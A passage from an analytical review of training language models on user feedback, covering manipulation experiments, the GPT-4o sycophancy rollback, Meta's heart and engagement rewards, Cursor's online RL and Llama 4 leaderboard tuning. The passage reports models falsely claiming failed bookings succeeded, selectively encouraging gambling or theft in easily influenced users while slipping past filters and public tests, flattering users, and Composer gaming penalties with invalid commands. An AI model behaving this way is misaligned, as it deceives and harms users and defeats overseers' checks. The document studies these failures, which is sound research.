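Carroll had earlier worked on an experiment about users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on ratings from people judging their own conversations, except that language models played all the people. The training went in rounds:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of opening situations, many with a short profile of the user.
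2. The assistant, Llama 3 8B, replied.
3. Another language model played the user and scored the conversation from 1 to 10.
4. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
5. An algorithm that learns from single answers marked good or bad updated the assistant, and the next round began.

The assistant had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every situation, but within a few rounds it was giving harmful answers. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error brought low scores. It agreed with political views, however extreme. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged people who wanted approval for gambling, drinking or theft. When a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from work, the assistant called the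 plan clever. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behavior.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then had most of the therapy users give low scores to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the assistant learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating the rest properly.

### How a few users can change a model

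A model that treated everyone alike could not have done this. Suppose 90% of easily influenced users and 10% of other users prefer a reply that encourages gambling. If easily influenced users are 2% of the total, the encouraging reply wins about 12% of all comparisons, and training suppresses it. But if something in the conversation reveals which group a user belongs to, the reward can differ between the groups. Under the formula for ideal reinforcement learning, with the strength β at 5, the odds of encouragement for the 2% grow by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. If the model originally gave them the encouraging reply once in a thousand times, it would now do so 98% of the time. The size of the group does not affect this result, as long as there are enough examples to learn from.

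How the experiment picked its examples probably contributed too. Only the top sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, counted as thumbs-up. The easily influenced users, 2% of the total, could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples if they gave the highest scores. Real thumbs-up ratings also come from a minority of users, so a small group that rates often or favorably could have a similar influence.

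In the main experiment, the cue was a line in the user's profile, such as a remark that the person trusts the chatbot too readily. Williams and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy, so they tried other cues with half of the users easily influenced:

- When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the assistant learned that users who liked red were the ones to encourage, and it learned this faster than with the original profiles.
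- When there was no profile and the opening messages gave little away, it struggled with a single exchange but managed with two.
- When the opening messages were identical, it had only the rest of the conversation to go on. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the easily influenced users and 20% of the others.

Assistants that remember past chats have many such cues about their users. Paid annotators who read strangers' conversations give the model no cues about themselves, so Williams and colleagues expect them to be harder to exploit individually. The researchers make an exception for annotators who chat with the model before rating it, as the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's early data did.

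### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed that same Anthropic data into the training, in effect adding paid crowdworkers' ratings to those of the simulated users. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when such safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The crowdworkers' conversations covered other situations, which may be why their ratings did little to counter the behaviour the simulated users rewarded.

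Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Each of the four versions of this filter helped in some settings, but none worked in all of them. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely claiming success and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this, although its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter caught the obvious cases, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones left in.

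The harmful models often scored about the same as the model they started from on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the tests showed no difference. Adding the safety data improved the test scores but did not remove the behaviour in the therapy conversations, so a company that relied on the tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

These results depend on how well a language model imitates a person pressing thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up smoking or gambling always enjoyed it. The experiment shows that a small group of users can be enough to teach harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that real users include such a group or that its members rate often enough to matter. There is some reason to think they might,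 since real participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to advice that told them they were right.

### Corrections that users type

A thumbs-up doesn't include a reason, but people often explain in their next message what was wrong with an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and 1.25% were praise, about a twentieth as many.

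Users' compliments are also suspect as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. In both, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints.

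The researchers took 20,000 conversations from each collection in which the user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer to the original request, once from the request alone and once with the first answer and the complaint included. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people for testing, and WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users.

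| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena site, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena site, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. Suppose the tenant asks for a letter, gets a polite one, and replies that it should be firmer. Training the model to write the firmer letter in response to the first request could teach it to write firm letters for everyone who makes that request, including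 people who want to stay on good terms with the landlord.

### Graders who miss the repair

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' complaints are useful and that AI graders fail to detect this. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a small one.

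Real complaints don't come with known correct answers, so the researchers also planted errors in good answers to hard questions, for example by reversing a condition in code. Full repair instructions raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. Simply stating that something was wrong also helped, but much less.

The graders failed when they compared the two revisions directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined real conversations in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, and otherwise chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. It could spot a mistake when nothing else differed, since it almost always preferred a good answer to a copy with one planted error. But revisions made without the complaint contained more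 changes of style, which seem to have swayed it.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. Human checkers agreed only weakly with Gemini about which real problems a revision had fixed (kappa = 0.24, against 0.81 for planted ones). The check also measured whether the revision did what the user asked, and users can be wrong. If a tenant wrongly insists that landlords have only a week to return a deposit, a letter that repeats the mistake would count as fixing the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the complaints that a language model classified as ones that should apply to anyone asking the same question, about 48% of the total. This filtering probably removed some false complaints.

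Poor grading explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. In a separate test, they had a reward model compare GPT-4o-mini's answers. Answers written with the complaint beat those written from the request alone 19% of the time when the reward model could not see the complaint, and 48% when it could. So a grader that doesn't know what the user wanted does undervalue the correction, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues say. But the complaint brought no advantage even when the grader could see it, perhaps because starting from a weak model's answer is worse than writing a new one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the complaint itself more fairly by having both versions revise the same answer, but they did no training. They expect their results to carry over to training, but nobody has yet shown that better graders would reverse the WildBench losses.

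### Training directly on conversations

Jin and colleagues avoid some of the guessing by giving the model a description of the user. A language model summarises each user's tastes, such as a liking for statistics, from their past conversations. When the user complains about an answer, the model rewrites it, and direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the rewrite for users who fit that description. This suits a population with divided tastes, such as a sample of 5,000 WildChat users in which 50% clearly preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred short ones.

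For requests without a complaint, the method generates 64 answers and has a reward model pick the best and worst for that user. No user rates these answers, so the model is trained on a reward model's prediction of the user's preferences. Jin and colleagues report that both versions beat their baselines on following instructions and on suiting the individual user, and that a study with human judges found the same.

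The rewrites also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. There was no public collection of real users correcting difficult maths, so Jin and colleagues took a dataset in which people had marked the faulty steps in a model's solutions and turned the marks into user messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete". The corrections were right because they came from careful annotators, but a user who can't solve the problem may not find the faulty step.

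Jin and colleagues found that filtering the conversations for quality was essential. One filter discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original answer. This protects against harmful or mistaken complaints, but if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about AI graders, it also discards some rewrites that did improve the answer.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no reward model. When a language model can also see the user's follow-up message, it gives different probabilities to possible next tokens, because the message shows what was wrong with its first answer. Training moves the probabilities it gives without the follow-up towards those it gives with it. Training on WildChat this way improved models on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without making them worse at other things. The method depends on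 how the model responds to a complaint, though. If it accepts a false deadline when the tenant insists on it, training could teach it to state that deadline in its first answer.

### The same model and both kinds of rater

The experiments differ in whose approval they use and in what they hold constant:

| Experiment | Source of approval or correction | What differs between the runs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
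| Wen and colleagues | Untimed judges, Chatbot Arena visitors or simple tests | Before and after training for approval | The model could rarely find the right answer in the reading task |
| Chandna and colleagues | Chatbot Arena visitors | Cut or full stories | No human judges |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Share of easily influenced users, and the safeguards | No real users |
| Liu and colleagues | Real users' complaints | Answers written with or without the complaint | AI graders may miss repairs |
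| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Real and simulated complaints | Revisions with or without the complaint | No training |
| Jin and colleagues | Real users' messages, simulated ones for maths | Training with or without what users wrote | No comparison with annotators' ratings of the same answers |

Wen and colleagues unintentionally came close to comparing two kinds of rater. In the reading task, they trained the same starting model once on the verdicts of outside judges and once on the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors, who rate answers to their own prompts. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 points in both cases. This is weak evidence about the raters, because the outside judges had assessed arguments about the stories while the visitors had compared answers on any subject. Also, neither reward model had access to the stories.

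In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to a reward model trained on users' heart reactions. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the reward models trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3. As the weight on hearts rose, real users gave more of them and the helpfulness score fell. The experiment isolates the effect of adding users' approval to that of annotators, but it doesn't show the effect of training on users' approval alone. The format of the feedback also differed, since annotators compared pairs of answers while users either left a heart or didn't.

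No published study appears to have trained the same model on annotators' ratings and on users' ratings with all else equal. A company with a comparison mode like ChatGPT's could run such a study. It would show annotators pairs of answers that users had already judged, train one reward model on the annotators' choices and another on the users', and use each to train a copy of the same assistant. Specialists would then check both assistants' answers for errors, and new users would try the assistants without knowing which was which. Adding crowdworkers who rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves would help separate the effect of writing the prompt from the effect of needing the answer.

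Careless clicks could still distort the comparison. Suppose attentive users choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, which gives that answer a score advantage of 0.85 in the reward model. If 40% of users click at random, the share falls to 62% and the advantage to 0.49. At the same training strength, the assistant trained on users' ratings would then be less sycophantic than if the ratings reflected only their real preferences, and users might look like safer raters than they are. A filter like Cai and Li's could remove some of the random votes, and training each assistant at several strengths would show whether the difference between the assistants came from the raters' preferences or from random clicks.

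## What happened when companies trained on user ratings

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have trained products partly on what users clicked or did, and have published some of the results. Each company also relied on annotators, experts or automatic tests, so their accounts show where users' ratings helped and where the company needed something else to correct them. None of them set out to compare users with paid annotators.

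### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

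The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including fresher data, memory of past chats and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose a model flatters users 30% of the time before reinforcement learning, and the main reward scores flattering answers 0.5 lower than honest ones. Each of three changes narrows that gap by 0.2. At the training strength used in earlier examples (β = 5), the trained model would flatter users 3% of the time with none of the changes and 9% with any one of them. With all three, flattering answers would score 0.1 higher than honest ones, and the model would flatter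 users 41% of the time.

How much of the flattery came from the thumbs data is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that users' feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that training had given too much weight to chats users liked. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs data, which would show how much that data contributed. The version it restored, from late March, was also too flattering, but OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else must have contributed to the flattery in March.

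### Why the tests before launch missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before launches measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, according to four employees, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

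Testers spent days with the model and could compare many conversations, so they could notice that its praise never varied. A single user, such as a tenant who is told that their letter to the landlord is excellent, has no way of knowing that everybody's letter gets the same praise. The testers were not certain, however. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not an explicit part of their hands-on testing.

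Users in general did not like the update either. Complaints began right after the release, when people could compare their chats publicly and test whether the model would praise absurd ideas. The people in the A/B test were also users, but OpenAI could not tell from their clicks and patterns of use why they liked an answer.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Users had also been more likely to return daily to the flattering version, so this would help only if satisfaction means more than coming back. The conflict between reducing flattery and keeping users continued after the rollback. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer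 version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's other changes gave people and tests more power to overrule users' approval. The company said it would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality even when A/B test results were good, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and give hands-on testers more say. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, but did not say it would stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

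### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues' hearts experiment is a cleaner test of what users' approval adds, because only the weight on hearts differed. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, but do so for only about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough hearts to learn from.

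They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't prove that more hearts would make people stay, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

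The A/B test gave each version at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Since the helpfulness score reflects annotators' judgments, the answers that earned more hearts would probably have pleased annotators less. The score also fell partly because a model that trains towards several goals at once has less room to improve on each. Han and colleagues consider some trade-off between goals unavoidable.

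The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart to close a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely to have one in the training data. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

But goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. The last row of the table has about 21,000 more messages containing "bye" per million than the first. If each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the change in tone, since the answers grew more cheerful without growing longer. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

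Users also rarely leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even when refusing is right. The reward model therefore gave low scores to some valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward model to offset the problem.

The heart predictor was more useful for evaluating chatbots than for training them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly for hearts, the predictor's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts during live tests, so Meta could use it to predict whether users would like a new version before releasing it. But when Meta trained the chatbot to raise the score, the chatbot could also do so by saying goodbye. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mostly measures positive tone.

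### Four faults in users' signals

Another team at Meta relied even less on user signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of a social chatbot, relying mainly on trained annotators. They also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. They kept only the models for continuing and thumbs-up, and used them to help rank candidate answers. The chatbot then learned to imitate the best answers. They considered all five signals unsuitable as a direct goal for reinforcement learning.

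Users often ignore a clarifying question and then reward the final answer. If an assistant asks a tenant who wants help with a letter whether they hope to stay in the flat, the tenant gives a thumbs-up only to the letter, even though the question may be what made it good. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score long answers above clarifying questions.

The second fault is flattery at the end of chats. Users tend to press thumbs-up as they leave, when messages such as "have a good night" are common, so the reward model credits the pleasantries. The goodbyes in Meta's other chatbot followed the same pattern, though users pressed a different button.

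The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies by type of use. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by detecting whether the user is in a romantic role-play or generating images, without assessing the quality of the answer. Differences in patient mix similarly distort comparisons between hospitals.

Finally, the reward models gave the latest answer credit for earlier turns, so any answer scored well if the user already sounded happy. Asking users to choose between two answers to the same message would avoid both this fault and the effect of the type of use, because both answers share the same conversation. It would also remove the timing problem, because the company would decide when to ask. But it interrupts the chat, and people chatting with a character may be less willing to accept that than people asking for a letter.

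Like Han and colleagues, the team found that the signals were still useful for comparing whole systems. In a small study, the continuation and thumbs-up models mostly ranked versions the same way as the annotators' reward model.

### What went wrong with version 12

The results for version 12, released in November 2024, do not prove that users' ratings had misled the team, though they can easily give that impression. Before releasing each version, Nie and colleagues measured its win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's. They measured this separately on conversations with users and on internal conversations, in which contractors, researchers and content specialists had chatted with the characters. They then ran an A/B test to measure breadth, which is how regularly the average user was active, and depth, which is how much people used the chatbot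 if they used it at all.

| Version | Win rate, internal conversations | Win rate, users' conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

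The reward model gave version 12 extremely high scores on users' conversations, but people used it slightly less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly but could not judge reliably. The fall in depth was small and, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, only just distinguishable from no change, whereas depth rose for every other version in the table.

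"Users' conversations" describes only where the chats came from. Nie and colleagues sent both kinds of conversation to paid annotators, who answered questions about the responses and ranked them by how engaging they were. The 70.7% therefore appears to reflect annotators' opinions of answers to users, and version 12's failure looks like too much optimisation against a reward model built on paid ratings. However, Nie and colleagues mention that failure among their reasons for not training directly on users' signals, which suggests that version 12 may have done so. They do not describe its rewards in enough detail to tell.

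They then recommended keeping win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Their figures don't fit this rule well. Versions 11 and 14 reached 66.5% and 68.1% on users' conversations, yet both gained a lot of engagement. A large gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version after launch. But a single failure isn't enough to establish either rule.

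Annotators' choices were not easy to learn from either. The team's latest reward model predicted 75% of the choices of annotators who read finished conversations, but only 65% for those who chatted with the character and rated it as they went. This gap fits the earlier evidence that people who take part in a conversation react to things that aren't in the transcript, though the two datasets may have differed in other ways. In another test, three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model matched about 60% of labels when the team picked one annotator's label at random, and about 71% when the team used only pairs on which all three agreed.

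Chatbots can pick up bad habits from earlier messages in a conversation rather than from annotators' or users' ratings. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages.

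### Code that developers accept or reject

Cursor's users have better information when they judge a suggestion than someone who leaves a heart. Cursor Tab suggests what a programmer will type next, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Programmers usually know what they were about to write, so they can judge a suggestion in a second or two. Ignoring a suggestion counts as rejecting it, so the company gets feedback on every suggestion and doesn't have to depend on the few people who press a feedback button.

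Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains on these verdicts. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it, so the model learns not to show suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. Users judge each suggestion, but the company sets the weights, and here one acceptance offsets three rejections. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the length of the suggestion.

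The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which implies that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, which a count of accepted suggestions would not show.

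The method can learn only from suggestions that the current model made, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives it far more feedback than any team of annotators could supply.

However, accepting a suggestion still expresses the programmer's opinion. The programmer presses Tab before running the code, so a plausible line with a hidden bug earns the full reward. A better test is whether the code stays in the project.

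### An agent that avoided bad marks

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor used users' responses to train Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on its own. Cursor produced a new version as often as every five hours, and each had to pass the company's automatic tests before release. In A/B tests, edits stayed in the codebase 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also responded 10% faster, which may itself have made users less dissatisfied. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

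Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. The model began issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Part of Composer's reward also came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The company noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

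Meta's reward models for thumbs ratings had the opposite problem and undervalued clarifying questions. Neither result shows how often users want to be asked. In both cases, the preference for or against questions came from which events the company counted and when it counted them. A company can therefore collect accurate ratings from the right people and still train a model to ask too many or too few questions.

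Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because people with work to do will complain, whereas a model that cheats in a simulated test just gets a higher score. That is plausible for failures that users can see, such as a file that hasn't changed. But the company's monitoring, rather than user complaints, caught the unnecessary questions, and the A/B test of GPT-4o suggests that many people don't object to flattery. Programmers also find out sooner than someone writing a letter to a landlord whether the AI's work was good, because a program that fails usually fails within minutes.

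### Models tuned for leaderboard votes

Companies can also train models to appeal to people other than their own users, such as the visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena, where a high ranking brings publicity. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 there, which put it second. Meta got that score with an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model it had released for download.

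LMArena, which ran the site, then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When the site controlled for length and formatting, it dropped to fifth place. The standard version later ranked 32nd. The fall may be smaller than the ranks suggest, since scores on the site are often close together.

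LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

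Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules encouraged this kind of tuning. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4 and could choose which score to make public. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been too high by luck. After 1,000 votes in close matches, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of 27 such scores is on average about two standard errors, or 22 points, above the true value. That would raise the predicted chance of winning an even match from 50% to 53%.

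LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points for 50 private versions with 3,000 votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes come in after release. That is true of luck, but new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes, because new visitors will like the emoticons as much as earlier ones did.

The two sides also disagree about how much the site's data helps a company that trains on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps a model give answers to Arena-style prompts that an AI judge rates highly, but human voters might respond differently.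 Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its product.

They also differ on whether tuning for votes is bad at all. LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models to suit millions of people's preferences, according to The Decoder. Whether it is positive depends on how closely the voters resemble the model's users, and on whether they can judge the answers. A visitor who asks a test question may really prefer the friendlier answer, but might choose differently if they needed the advice.

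The site's rules are now stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a company that wants a score for an early release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will make public. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model from the ranking until it completes a new evaluation. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several private versions and receive conversation data from those tests, so they can keep tuning for voters as long as they release the model they tuned.

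### What each company left to users

| Product | What users decided | What annotators, experts or tests decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | One of several reward signals, and in practice the launch | The main reward signal, from a source OpenAI has not named, and the automatic tests |
| Meta AI with hearts | A reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 | Rewards for helpfulness and safety |
| CharacterFlywheel | Part of the ranking of candidate answers, and engagement in A/B tests | The main reward |
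| Cursor Tab | Whether each suggestion was good | How many rejections an acceptance is worth |
| Cursor Composer | The reward, through their responses to its work | Whether a version passed the tests for release |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental version | Its leaderboard rank | Not disclosed |

Cursor's reward depended more on users than the other companies' did, and users can detect mistakes most easily in its products. These cases can't establish that users make good trainers when they can check the answer, because the products also differ in the kind and amount of feedback and in how often the company updated the model. Cursor's reward also led to bad habits in its models, which the company could fix within days because it released new versions several times a day.

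Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gave to the thumbs data, and Cursor has not said how many of its attempts failed. Han and colleagues properly controlled for the weight on hearts, but not for who gave the ratings. For example, Meta's chatbot may have learned to say goodbye because users were the raters, or because the rating was a single optional click. Paid annotators who could leave a heart whenever they liked might also have left it at the end of the conversation.
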